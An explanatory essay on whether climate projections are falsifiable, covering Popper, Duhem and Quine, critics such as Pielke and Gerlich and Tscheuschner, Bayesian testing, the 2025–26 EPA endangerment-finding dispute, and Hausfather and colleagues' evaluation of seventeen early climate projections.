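# Unfalsifiability charges against climate projections, the philosophers' answers, and their bearing on AI risk claims

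## What a climate projection says and what could count against it

A climate projection predicts roughly how much the climate will change if greenhouse gas emissions follow a certain course. Climate scientists make projections with computer models of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, and governments consult these projections when deciding how far to cut emissions and how high to build sea walls. Critics object that nobody could ever show a projection to be wrong, because the years it describes are decades away and modellers will find a way to accommodate whatever the weather does in the meantime. Their charge, in the vocabulary of the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), is that projections are unfalsifiable. Climate scientists and philosophers of science have answered it in several ways. Which answers work, and why, also matters to people who warn of catastrophic risks from artificial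 intelligence, because they now face much the same charge.

Whether the charge is fair depends on what a projection commits its makers to, and on what it would take to refute one.

### Weather and climate

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a particular place and time. *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary to the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines climate in the narrow sense as average weather, or more rigorously as the mean and variability of quantities such as temperature, rainfall and wind over a long period, traditionally 30 years.

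Forecasters can rarely predict the weather accurately much beyond a week, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in measuring today's conditions grow quickly. In *Climate Science* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Parker explains why chaos need not prevent useful climate projections for the 2090s. A weather forecaster tries to predict the order in which conditions will unfold, while a climate scientist tries to predict only their distribution over several decades. For example, we can predict in January that Toronto will be warmer in July because it will get more sunlight, even though we can't forecast the temperature there on 14 July.

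The 30-year convention can combine two different climates in one set of statistics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* gives the example of a meteorite that strikes in the middle of the period and leaves the Earth much colder. The convention also makes testing slow, because one hot summer or cold winter is a single draw from the distribution, and it takes decades of draws to see whether the distribution has shifted.

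Climate scientists use "prediction" more narrowly than "projection". In the IPCC glossary, a climate prediction starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates how it will actually evolve over the coming seasons or years. A projection estimates how the climate would respond to a scenario, an assumed course of emissions or concentrations that may not come about. Parker reports that the IPCC's sixth assessment projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 of 0.2 to 1.0°C in a low-emissions scenario and 2.4 to 4.8°C in a high-emissions one. Each range applies only to its own scenario. If the world followed the low-emissions path and warmed by 3°C, that would count against the first range, even though 3°C falls within the second.

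### From emissions to warming

Between the scenario and the temperature lies a chain of physical steps. Emissions raise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air. The higher concentration reduces the heat that escapes to space, and the resulting change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, is a forcing. Volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output are forcings as well, and so are aerosols, the fine particles from industry, many of which reflect sunlight and cool the planet. A simple equation links forcing to warming:

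N = F − λΔT

Here F is the forcing, ΔT is the warming so far, λ is the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree it warms, and N is the energy the Earth is still gaining. Warming continues as long as N is above zero. When N reaches zero, the climate has settled and the warming equals F/λ. With illustrative values of 4 watts per square metre for F and 1.3 for λ, that warming is about 3°C.

Most of the difficulty lies in estimating λ, because warming causes further changes that amplify or dampen it. Melting ice uncovers darker ground or water, which absorbs more sunlight. This lowers λ and increases the eventual warming. Clouds may respond in several ways at once.

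Scientists summarise the climate's response to carbon dioxide with two numbers. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide once the climate has settled. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The transient climate response, or TCR, is the warming at the moment of doubling in an idealised experiment in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year and so doubles in 70 years. TCR is smaller because the oceans are still taking up heat in year 70 (N is still positive). It is also easier to compare with the observed record, because the real climate has been warming under a gradual rise in carbon dioxide and is far from settled.

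The climate also fluctuates without any change in forcing, which is called internal variability. A familiar example is El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for a year or so. Over a few years, internal variability can hide a warming trend or exaggerate it. Its size is hard to estimate from the thermometer record, which is short and covers a time when forcings were also changing, so scientists often estimate it from long model runs with outside conditions held constant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that models disagree considerably about its size, and that using models to decide how much of a departure from a projection counts as noise is potentially circular. Anyone who excuses a failed projection by appealing to internal variability has to address these problems.

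### Inside a climate model

The simplest climate models treat the Earth as a single point that receives sunlight and radiates heat. The models behind the main projections divide the atmosphere and oceans into a three-dimensional grid, with points on the order of 100 kilometres apart horizontally in the atmosphere and some 50 vertical layers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science*. At each point, the computer solves equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy to calculate temperature, pressure and wind. It then moves the simulation forward by 10 to 30 minutes and solves them again. Simulating a century takes weeks or months on a supercomputer. To start a run, modellers supply an initial state and the forcings. The forcings come from historical estimates for runs that cover the past and from a scenario for runs that cover the future.

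Many important climate processes are too small for a model's grid to capture. A typical cloud is far smaller than a grid cell, so the model cannot compute it from the basic equations. Modellers instead use a parameterisation, a simplified formula that estimates the average effect of clouds in a cell from conditions such as the cell's temperature and humidity. These formulas are based partly on physical understanding and partly on observation, and usually none is obviously best. Modelling groups choose different ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes much of the spread in simulated responses to greenhouse gases to these choices, above all to the treatment of clouds.

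Parameterisations contain numbers that nobody knows precisely. Modellers tune a model by adjusting those numbers until its output fits chosen observations, which may concern a single process or the global temperature. Modelling groups have seldom documented their tuning in detail. This gives critics reasonable grounds for objecting, since a model tuned to match a record seems to deserve less credit for matching it, though how much less is disputed.

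A single model gives only one group's projection. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), groups around the world run the same set of experiments on their own models and deposit the results in a shared database. By 2020, its sixth phase, CMIP6, included 89 model versions from 35 groups, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though many of the models share code and assumptions. A collection of runs like this is called an ensemble. The IPCC, a body of volunteer experts convened under the United Nations, has reviewed the research every five to seven years since 1990 and has based its recent conclusions about future climate on CMIP results.

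### "Likely" and "very likely"

The IPCC gives ordinary words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. It also rates confidence on a separate scale, which depends on the type of evidence and how far experts agree, as Bradley, Frigg and colleagues explain in *Philosophy of Climate science*.

Parker describes how the panel arrived at a typical range in its fifth assessment, in 2013. It fitted a normal distribution, or bell curve, to the warming that the CMIP models projected under one scenario, and took the middle 90 per cent. That range would have been "very likely" if the spread of the models had captured all the uncertainty. The panel knew that the models have limitations the spread does not reflect, so it downgraded the range by one step, to "likely". For a moderately high emissions scenario, the likely range was 1.4 to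 3.1°C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. Parker notes that one could question both the choice of a normal distribution and the decision to downgrade by one step rather than two.

The projection does rule out some outcomes, though without a sharp cutoff. A "likely" range allows up to one chance in three that the outcome will fall outside it, so a warming of 1.3°C under that scenario would be only weak evidence against the projection. No warming at all would be much stronger evidence. Even if the range holds only 66 per cent of the probability, and the distribution is still bell-shaped, that outcome lies about two and a half standard deviations below the centre, and the chance of it or a cooler one is well under one in a hundred.

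### Popper's criterion

Popper wanted to know what separates science from other bold claims about the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his favourite contrast, between Einstein's general relativity and Freud's psychoanalysis. Einstein's theory implied that the sun would bend starlight by a specific amount, different from what Newton's theory implied, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted it. Popper thought that psychoanalysis could not be contradicted in this way, because an analyst could explain a man pushing a child into the water by a repressed desire, and another man diving in to save the child by the same desire, successfully sublimated.

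Popper's chapter *Falsifiability*, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1935; English edition 1959), defines a theory as falsifiable if it is inconsistent with some conceivable statements of particular fact, its "potential falsifiers". This standard is easy to meet, and later philosophers have also asked for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false.

Whether a theory has potential falsifiers is a matter of logic, but its defenders can still evade a falsifier when one turns up. *Falsifiability* lists the standard evasions: inventing an ad hoc hypothesis, quietly changing a definition, and casting doubt on the observer or on the theorist's competence. Popper admitted that no analysis of a theory's wording can exclude these moves. He proposed a rule of conduct instead, under which scientists may add an auxiliary hypothesis to a theory in trouble only if the addition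 makes the whole more testable.

Nineteenth-century astronomers followed the rule when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied. They supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and in 1846 found Neptune. Popper's example of breaking the rule was Marxism, which had predicted that revolution would come first in the most advanced economies. When it did not, Marxists in his view explained the failure away without making a new prediction that could be tested.

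### Where the blame falls

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem had already explained, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, why a failed prediction leaves room for argument. No hypothesis yields a prediction without other assumptions, including some about how the instruments work. A failure shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient without taking the patient apart, rather than a watchmaker, who can inspect each wheel separately.

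The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge. He argued that we could hold on to any belief "come what may" by changing enough of our other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the practical difficulty with the case of Mercury, which also strayed from its Newtonian orbit. Astronomers had correctly explained Uranus's orbit by postulating another planet, so they did the same for Mercury and called the planet Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist, and this time the error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's theory corrected.

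Popper wrote that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced," because a defender can always call the experimental results unreliable. Scientists often credit him with the view that one contrary observation refutes a theory, a misreading that the historian Helge Kragh (2012) corrects in *Criteria of Science, Cosmology, and Lessons of History*. Popper took falsifiability to be necessary for science but not sufficient. He even allowed dogmatism a small place, because he thought scientists who give up a theory too easily will never find out what it can do. He also required a reproducible effect for a falsification, so a few stray observations would not be enough.

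Suppose a model projects 0.6°C of warming over 30 years under scenario S, but thermometers record 0.3°C. In Duhem's analysis, the prediction rested on four premises, at least one of which must be false: that the model's physics is right, that the world's emissions and other forcings followed S, that internal variability roughly cancelled out over the period, and that the temperature record is accurate.

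The emissions are the easiest to check. If the world emitted less than S assumed, the projection's condition was never met, and the shortfall alone is little evidence about the physics. Scientists can measure the actual forcings and work out what the model projects from them. This correction matters a great deal in judging old forecasts.

Internal variability is a more tempting excuse. A defender who says only that "it must have been natural fluctuation" is doing what Popper warned against. The explanation becomes respectable when it makes predictions that could fail. For example, a defender who blames a run of cool years in the tropical Pacific must expect ocean measurements to show that coolness and warming to speed up once it passes.

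Raw temperature readings need correcting, even though doubting the observations looks like the worst defence of all, since it is on Popper's own list of dodges. Stations move, towns grow up around them, and sailors have used different kinds of bucket at different times to collect sea water. Other people can check the corrections by redoing them. After sceptics complained that the standard analyses exaggerated the warming, the independent group Berkeley Earth used a much larger set of station records and a quite different statistical method, and confirmed the twentieth-century warming, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another reconstruction used surface air pressure, sea temperatures and sea ice instead of land thermometers, and showed similar warming over land.

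The remaining explanation is that the model's physics is wrong. Parker argues that when a model fails a test, scientists have grounds for doubting the hypothesis to the extent that they have good reason to think the other explanations unlikely. If emissions followed S, the oceans show no unusual cooling and independent records agree, scientists have good reason to doubt the model. But the physics includes many claims, and the failure would count against some more than others. Warming of only half the projected amount would be much stronger evidence that the model's clouds amplify warming too strongly, or that its TCR is too high, than that carbon dioxide does not warm the planet.

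## The charge that climate models fit any outcome

People who call climate projections unfalsifiable can mean four things. Some mean that modellers never accept an observation as a contradiction, because they call both cold and warm winters "consistent with" the models. Others mean that a projection is conditional on a scenario, so modellers can blame the scenario whenever the projection fails. Others mean that the projected decades are so distant that few of today's critics will see the result. And some mean that modellers adjusted their models to fit the temperature record and then offered the fit as evidence.

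These complaints need different answers. Scientists can rule out the emissions scenario as an excuse for a failed projection by rerunning the model with actual emissions. A projection for the 2090s can't be checked for decades, but the same model also projects the 2030s. A model tuned to fit the twentieth century perfectly can still fail in the twenty-first. The most serious complaint is that no observation is allowed to count against the models, because if that were true, waiting longer and measuring better would not help.

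### Pielke's question

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. made this charge in a February 2008 blog post, *The Consistent-With Game* (Pielke 2008). He was responding to RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, which had just explained that a cold Antarctica did not contradict the models. By his account, RealClimate had already said the same of every possible eight-year temperature trend, almost any trend in the tropics, and a wide range of behaviour in storms and El Niño. He asked its writers, "What behavior of the climate system would contradict models of global warming?" and wanted them to name the variables and time scales.

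Pielke wrote in the post that he favoured strong action to cut emissions and to adapt to warming. He worried that scientists who defended the models against every observation would lead the public to see the models as "truth machines", and that these scientists would lose the public's trust when a projection failed. He suspected that they avoided talking about falsification because sceptics would use it as ammunition, and he agreed that sceptics would. He thought models were mostly useful for exploring how the climate might behave, rather than for predicting what it would do.

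His list of consistent observations proves less than it seems to. Every theory is compatible with countless observations, often because it doesn't address them. Newton's laws, for example, are consistent with a coin landing heads and with its landing tails, and nobody counts that against them. A theory should also rule out something we might plausibly see. Pielke asked for an observation of that kind, and his question deserved a direct answer.

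### Gerlich and Tscheuschner's criteria

The German physicists Gerlich and Tscheuschner (2007) went much further. *Falsification Of The Atmospheric CO2 Greenhouse Effects Within The Frame Of Physics* listed twelve criteria for a theory in the exact sciences, including that it agree with observations, make predictions, be reproducible and be "falsifiable and testable". They doubted that computer climate models could ever meet these criteria, and concluded that claims about human-caused warming derived from the models lie "outside any science".

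Their main evidence was the IPCC's use of scenarios. They quoted its explanation that scenarios are alternative images of the future and that any single emissions path is highly uncertain, and called this a pseudo-scientific method. But a scenario is an input to a model. An engineer can calculate how a bridge would behave in a 150 km/h wind without predicting such a wind, and the calculation can still be wrong.

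The paper also contradicts its own charge. Gerlich and Tscheuschner claimed to have falsified the greenhouse effect by showing that it violates the second law of thermodynamics. If they were right, projections that depend on the effect would be false rather than untestable. Their refutation fails because the second law forbids a net flow of heat from a cold body to a warmer one, and the greenhouse effect involves no such flow. Greenhouse gases slow the loss of heat from the warm surface, much as a blanket does.

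Their complaint about curve fitting is stronger. They repeated a remark they attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that with four free parameters he could describe everything an elephant does, and with a fifth he could make it fly. Climate models have many more than five uncertain parameters, so how far their fit to past data supports them depends on which data modellers used to set those parameters. The philosopher Joel Katzav has made this point more carefully.

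### One Earth and no laboratory

The physicist Valerio Lucarini raised some of the same doubts from inside the field. In *Towards a definition of climate science* (2002), he argued that the usual standards of validation do not apply to climate science because it has no laboratory in which to test theories by experiment. Scientists can check a model only against past data, which are patchy and imprecise, and internal variability in both the model and the real climate makes it hard to tell whether the model has passed. Even a clear pass would not guarantee good projections, though a clear failure would show that something in the model is wrong.

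Lucarini's later paper *Modelling Complexity* (2011) compares climate science with particle physics. Particle physicists reject a model that gets even one observable quantity wrong. Climate scientists who followed that rule would have to discard every model. They also lack an agreed list of quantities to check. Particle physicists can tell from their equations what to measure, such as a particle's mass, whereas climate modellers can choose among endless averages and trends.

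Lucarini thought that this obliged climate scientists to give their answers as probabilities, not that it made climate science bad science. He criticised the IPCC because its 2001 projection of 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming between 1990 and 2100 gave no probability for any part of that range. He preferred two studies that gave probabilities. Wigley and Raper gave a 90 per cent range of 1.7 to 4.9°C, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave one of 1.1 to 4.5°C. Both teams included uncertainty about future emissions in their ranges, so they could not easily blame the emissions scenario if actual warming fell outside them.

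Lucarini overstated the difference between climate science and other sciences. Geologists cannot rerun the formation of the Alps, yet they test theories about it. Laboratories can also test parts of a climate model, such as the way carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. And scientists can wait and test a model against data that did not exist when they built it. But he was right that one failed comparison is not enough to reject a model. If every model gets something wrong, scientists need to ask whether the projection depends on what the model gets wrong.

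### Testing the theory in pieces

A RealClimate reader had answered Pielke along these lines, asking which part of the science he wanted to falsify and comparing his question to asking how to falsify the theory of evolution. A theory that explains many things is hard to refute as a whole, but scientists can test its parts. Pielke quoted the reader's reply as an example of an easy answer to a difficult question. Two correspondents, David Benson and Pat Cassen, objected that he had passed over the more specific answers he had received.

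The comparison with evolution is reasonable, and testing the parts also eases the problem Duhem described. A claim about how much water vapour the air gains per degree of warming relies on far fewer assumptions than a claim about global temperature in 2100, so if it fails, the faulty assumption is easier to find.

The danger is that scientists blame each failure on one small part of the theory, and the theory as a whole never loses credibility. This happened in the same discussion, when a critic pointed out that the models had predicted too much warming in the tropical atmosphere. Benson replied that the models must still lack some of the physics, "So new models are built." He admitted that this made judging them like "aiming at a moving target". Popper's rule would allow the repair only if it made the models more testable, and Parker has warned against explaining failures away. Scientists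 who want to test the theory in pieces therefore need to say beforehand which pieces matter to the projection. The feedbacks that amplify warming, for example, matter a great deal to global temperature in 2100, much more than the temperature of Antarctica over a few decades.

### Degrees of confirmation

Benson, a retired computer scientist, also proposed giving up refutation altogether. In Bayesian reasoning, evidence makes a hypothesis more or less probable, and never strictly disproves it. To compare hypothesis H with a rival K in the light of evidence E, one calculates the Bayes factor:

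P(E | H) / P(E | K)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if hypothesis H is true, divided by its probability if hypothesis K is true. A ratio of 10 means the evidence is ten times as probable under H. Benson took "consistent with" to be a loose way of saying that the evidence favours one hypothesis over another. That reading is generous, since an observation can be consistent with H and still favour K.

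An example with invented numbers illustrates the method. Suppose H implies warming of 0.2°C per decade and K implies none, and internal variability scatters eight-year trends around either value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2°C per decade. Eight years without warming are then only about 1.6 times as probable under K as under H, which is very weak evidence for K. Trends over 30 years scatter much less. If their standard deviation is 0.05°C per decade, 30 years without warming are about 3,000 times as probable under K as under H.

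That answers the half of Pielke's question that concerns time scales. RealClimate's writers could accept nearly any eight-year trend as consistent with the models without being evasive, as long as they would not accept the same trend over 30 years.

Suppose the supporters of H allow for more uncertainty and widen their standard deviation for 30-year trends to 0.2°C per decade, while K stays the same. A flat 30-year trend would now favour K by only about 7 to 1, and warming at exactly 0.2°C per decade would favour H by about 750 to 1 instead of 3,000 to 1. The wider error bars weaken the possible evidence against H far more than the possible evidence for it, so critics are right that vagueness protects a projection, even if the vagueness is honest.

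Another reader, John Reynolds, told Benson that "not inconsistent with" does not mean "likely", and asked how improbable an observation would have to be before it disproved the models. Benson answered that no observation would, because Bayesian reasoning only makes models more or less probable. He also conceded that the main project for comparing climate models did not yet seem to be using formal Bayesian methods. His reply is sound in principle, but a government deciding whether to rely on a projection needs somebody to do the Bayesian calculation and to say in advance what result would change the decision.

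### Failures that people have named

Some people have said what would count against the models, or against a rival view. The climate scientist John Christy wrote to Pielke in 2008 about one such test. He and his colleagues had gathered 67 model runs whose average surface warming in the tropics since 1979 matched observations, and found that the runs showed much more warming higher in the atmosphere than had been observed. Christy called the result "a good example of falsification". The hypothesis he considered falsified was about the "vertical structure of heating", which is narrower than the claim that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Other scientists disputed the comparison, but Christy had specified a variable, a region and a period.

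The ranges that Lucarini preferred also exclude outcomes. Wigley and Raper's 90 per cent range leaves about a 5 per cent chance of warming below 1.7°C between 1990 and 2100, if the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends. Warming of 1.5°C would therefore count heavily against their forecast, but it would fall well within the MIT range. Warming of 1.2°C would have counted against the IPCC's range of 1.4 to 5.8°C, but nobody could have said how strongly, because the panel had attached no probabilities.

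The critics' own position can also be tested. Richard Lawson pointed out in *Climate Science & Falsifiability* (2014) that people who expect little warming have their own hypothesis, that doubling carbon dioxide will eventually warm the planet by only 0.5 to 1°C. Without feedbacks the figure would be about 1.2°C, so their hypothesis requires feedbacks that dampen warming overall. Sceptical scientists had suggested that clouds might provide them, but Lawson cited measurements by Andrew Dessler in 2010 which suggested that clouds amplify warming instead. He concluded that the hypothesis had been refuted, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from one set of cloud measurements. Refuting 1°C would also not by itself establish 3°C. Still, the measurements tested both positions, because evidence of strongly dampening feedbacks would have counted against the mainstream estimate.

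A narrow range is not enough if everyone expects the same outcome. The blogger Larry Kummer, in *Insights from Karl Popper* (2016), recalled Popper's view that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky. Kummer argued that because the world had been warming since the late nineteenth century, anybody could have predicted more warming without knowing about greenhouse gases. He proposed taking the models from the IPCC's past assessments, running them with the emissions and other inputs later observed, and comparing the results with later temperatures. That would meet two of the four complaints, since modellers could not have tuned the models to future data and could no longer blame a failed prediction on the scenario. Kummer doubted that even this test would be risky enough to justify expensive policies. His doubt is fair if the models only match the old trend, but a correct prediction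 of how far warming will depart from that trend would be a risky one.

### The dispute in US policy

In 2025 the argument over climate models became part of a dispute over American regulation. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate a pollutant once the agency formally judges that emissions of it contribute to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains. EPA made this judgement, called an "endangerment finding", for carbon dioxide and five other greenhouse gases in 2009. On 29 July 2025 its administrator, Lee Zeldin, signed a proposal to withdraw the finding.

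On the same day, the Department of Energy released *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors: Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. The department's *Notice of availability* (2025) described the review as a draft and asked for comments. Guillén and Chemnick reported in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (2026) that EPA's proposal drew heavily on the review, and that emails showed the group's task was to supply EPA with a scientific case.

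The blog MasterResource reprinted the DOE report's conclusion, which includes a call to "re-evaluate climate models to address biases and uncertainties". Spencer (2025), a co-author of the report, was blunter on his own site. In *Some Thoughts on Our DOE Report Regarding CO2 Impacts on the U.S. Climate*, he wrote that long-term warming had been weaker than expected, and that the models that inform energy policy are "not fit for purpose" because they still disagree by up to a factor of three.

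This complaint differs from Pielke's. Claiming that warming has been weaker than expected implies that something the models ruled out has happened. Disagreement among the models by a factor of three makes the ensemble as a whole hard to refute, but it makes individual models easier to refute, because they cannot all be right.

Many scientists rejected the report. Science Feedback's *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science* collected some of their objections. The climate news site Carbon Brief counted more than 100 false or misleading claims, and Public Citizen's *Technical Comment Response to DOE CWG Report* (2025) cited that count to the department. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government, concluded in a 135-page assessment that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. But *Credible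 climate planning* notes that the Academies cited no research by the report's authors and mentioned the report only briefly. Their assessment gave a competing account of the evidence and left the report's detailed claims about models for others to answer.

In 2026 a RealClimate writer examined some of those claims, including Spencer's comparison of modelled and observed summer warming in the US Corn Belt. The writer objected that Spencer had ignored the uncertainty in the observed trend and the spread among different runs of the same model. This is a good objection, because the real climate is like a single roll of a die. The average roll is 3.5, which no single roll can match, and even a perfect model's average would usually differ from the observed climate. But allowing for the spread brings back Pielke's worry, because a model whose runs vary more can pass more easily. Scientists who use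 the spread to defend a model should also check that the model varies about as much as the real climate does.

EPA finalised its decision on 12 February 2026 and published it six days later. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the 2009 finding and repealed all of EPA's greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, but it did not rule that the science was wrong. EPA argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change, and that doing so would be futile anyway. It dropped the scientific argument it had proposed the previous July, and stated in a footnote that it was not relying on the Department of Energy's report for any part of the decision. Opponents have sued, and the law firm Davis Polk expects the case to reach the Supreme Court.

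EPA wrote that Zeldin "continues to harbor concerns" about the science, and it appealed to falsifiability in explaining why. It called falsifiability "a core tenet of empirical science" and took it to mean that science "can always be updated or changed in light of new evidence". Popper meant instead that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. People can update almost any theory, including one that rules out nothing, and Popper criticized the Marxists because they kept updating theirs.

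EPA used a simple climate model called FaIR to show that regulating vehicles would be futile. The model's uncertainty ranges are based partly on larger climate models and past observations. EPA calculated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American cars and trucks would lower global temperature by about 0.013°C in 2050 and 0.037°C in 2100. It said it was assuming the model's validity only for this decision.

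The calculation's baseline is a projection with a stated range. Under an intermediate emissions scenario, EPA projected that the world would warm by 0.53°C between 2027 and 2050, with a 95 per cent range of 0.32 to 0.84°C. This excludes warming slower than about 0.14°C per decade or faster than about 0.37°C per decade. The range reflects uncertainty in the model's parameters, and one El Niño year could push the temperature outside it, so a fair test would compare averages over several years. The projection would fail if the world warmed by only 0.1°C over that period, with emissions close to the scenario and no large volcanic eruption.

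## Forecasts published before the warming they predicted

Hargreaves and Annan (2014), in *Can we trust climate models?*, conceded that one could call long-term projections unfalsifiable in practice, because governments cannot wait a century before deciding what to do. But climate scientists have published projections since about 1970, and the early ones are now old enough to check. They also avoid the problem of tuning, since a modeller in 1975 could not adjust a model to fit the temperatures of 1995.

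### Seventeen old projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) made the fullest check of these forecasts in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They searched for papers up to the early 1990s that gave future global temperatures for at least two dates and the future carbon dioxide concentrations those temperatures were based on. They found 14 projections in eleven papers and added the main projection from each of the IPCC's first three assessments (1990, 1995 and 2001). They left the 2007 assessment out of the main analysis because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

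The 17 projections were selected by a fixed rule, which prevented choosing only the accurate ones. The rule also excluded anyone who forecast temperature without forecasting carbon dioxide, so the projections all come from people who already thought carbon dioxide mattered.

Hausfather and colleagues compared each projection with five temperature records, from the year it was published to 2017, or to its last year if that came sooner. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten of the 17 met this test. Four projected too much warming: one by the economist William Nordhaus in 1977, one by Schneider and Thompson in 1981, and two of the three scenarios that James Hansen of NASA published with colleagues in 1988. Three projected too little: Rasool and Schneider's 1971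 projection, one of Hansen's two from 1981, and the remaining 1988 scenario.

They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of a forecast of no change at all. The economist Matthew Lilley, quoted in *Epstein Audit I*, points out that the score amounts to:

skill = 1 − |projected trend − observed trend| / |observed trend|

A perfect projection scores 1, and a projection of either no warming or twice the observed warming scores 0. All 17 projections scored above 0, and the average was 0.69, which means that the typical projection missed by about 31 per cent of the observed warming. As Lilley notes, the score falls equally for too much and too little warming, so a good average cannot show whether the models tended to project too much.

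### Warming per unit of forcing

Kummer proposed rerunning each old model with the actual emissions. This would be the best way to separate errors in the model's physics from errors in its assumed emissions, but it is often impossible. Researchers who tried it with Hansen's 1988 model found that the code had changed since then and now gave substantially different results.

Hausfather and colleagues instead compared the warming per unit of forcing in each projection with the warming per unit of forcing in the real world. The energy equation from the first section, N = F − λΔT, explains why this can work. While forcing rises gradually, the oceans take up heat roughly in proportion to the warming so far, so N is about κΔT, where κ measures how readily they absorb it. Substituting this into the equation gives ΔT = F/(λ + κ). Warming is then proportional to forcing, and the ratio between them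 depends on the physics and not on how fast emissions grew. Multiplying the ratio by the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide turns it into an estimate of TCR:

implied TCR = F2x × ΔT / ΔF

Hausfather and colleagues set F2x at 3.7 watts per square metre. For example, if the world warmed by 0.5°C while the forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre, the implied TCR would be 1.85°C. They counted only human forcings in ΔF, because a volcanic eruption changes the forcing too suddenly for temperature to keep pace.

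On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The average skill was again 0.69.

### Hansen's 1988 projections

Hansen's projections are the best known of the 17, because he presented them to the US Congress in June 1988. *How well have climate models projected global warming?* (Hausfather, 2017) describes Hansen's model as one of the first modern climate models. It had nine atmospheric layers and grid cells measuring 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude. Its equilibrium climate sensitivity was 4.2°C, near the top of the IPCC's current very likely range.

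Hansen ran the model on three scenarios. Emissions grew exponentially in Scenario A and more slowly in Scenario B. In Scenario C, drastic cuts held the forcing roughly constant after 2000. He wrote at the time that B was "perhaps the most plausible", so later evaluators did not have to pick the most likely scenario in hindsight.

Scenario B overshot the observed warming by about 54 per cent between 1988 and 2017. Its skill against "no change" should therefore be about 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. Hausfather and colleagues give 0.48, the median over many combinations of temperature records and uncertainties.

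Hansen's projection of carbon dioxide was nearly right. Scenario B had 401 parts per million in 2016, and the actual figure was 404. But he assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, industrial gases (including refrigerants) that governments later restricted under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The forcing in Scenario B therefore grew 27 per cent faster than the real forcing. Dividing the warming ratio of 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21 per cent too much for each unit of forcing. That error is within the uncertainty, and the skill score rises to 0.79.

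Part of the remaining 21 per cent excess comes from comparing different kinds of temperature. The old models calculated air temperature everywhere, whereas the observed records use water temperature over the oceans, which rises more slowly. Hausfather and colleagues put the effect at about 7 per cent of the trend. Allowing for it would reduce the excess to about 13 per cent.

The table gives the skill scores for seven of the 17 projections, with the verdict on each.

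| Projection | Period | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91, consistent | 0.41, too high |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19, too low | 0.42, too low |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83, consistent | 0.83, consistent |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38, too high | 0.81, consistent |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48, too high | 0.79, consistent |
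| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66, too low | 0.28, too high |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63, consistent | 0.86, consistent |

### Whether the correction is an escape

Adjusting a failed forecast after the fact would be the sort of rescue Popper warned against if modellers could choose the adjustment freely, but they have to use estimates of the actual forcing. Scientists derive these largely from measured concentrations of gases, without using the old models, and Hausfather and colleagues used a set of 1,000 such estimates to allow for the uncertainty. Aerosols are the weak point. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the Hausfather paper, names them as the main source of uncertainty in the forcing in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019).

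The correction also hurt as many projections as it helped, so it was not an excuse for failed ones. Of the 17 skill scores, eight rose, eight fell and one stayed the same, which is why the average did not change. Mitchell's projection had the second-highest score on warming over time, but the correction turned it from a pass into a failure.

Three projections failed even after the correction: Mitchell's, Rasool and Schneider's, and Hansen's Scenario C. Rasool and Schneider's is the clearest case of a model with the wrong physics, with a climate sensitivity of only 0.8°C. Schneider explained the errors in 1975, which included omitting how the upper atmosphere adjusts to more carbon dioxide. He and Thompson redid the calculation in 1981, before most of the warming had happened, and their new version passed on the forcing measure.

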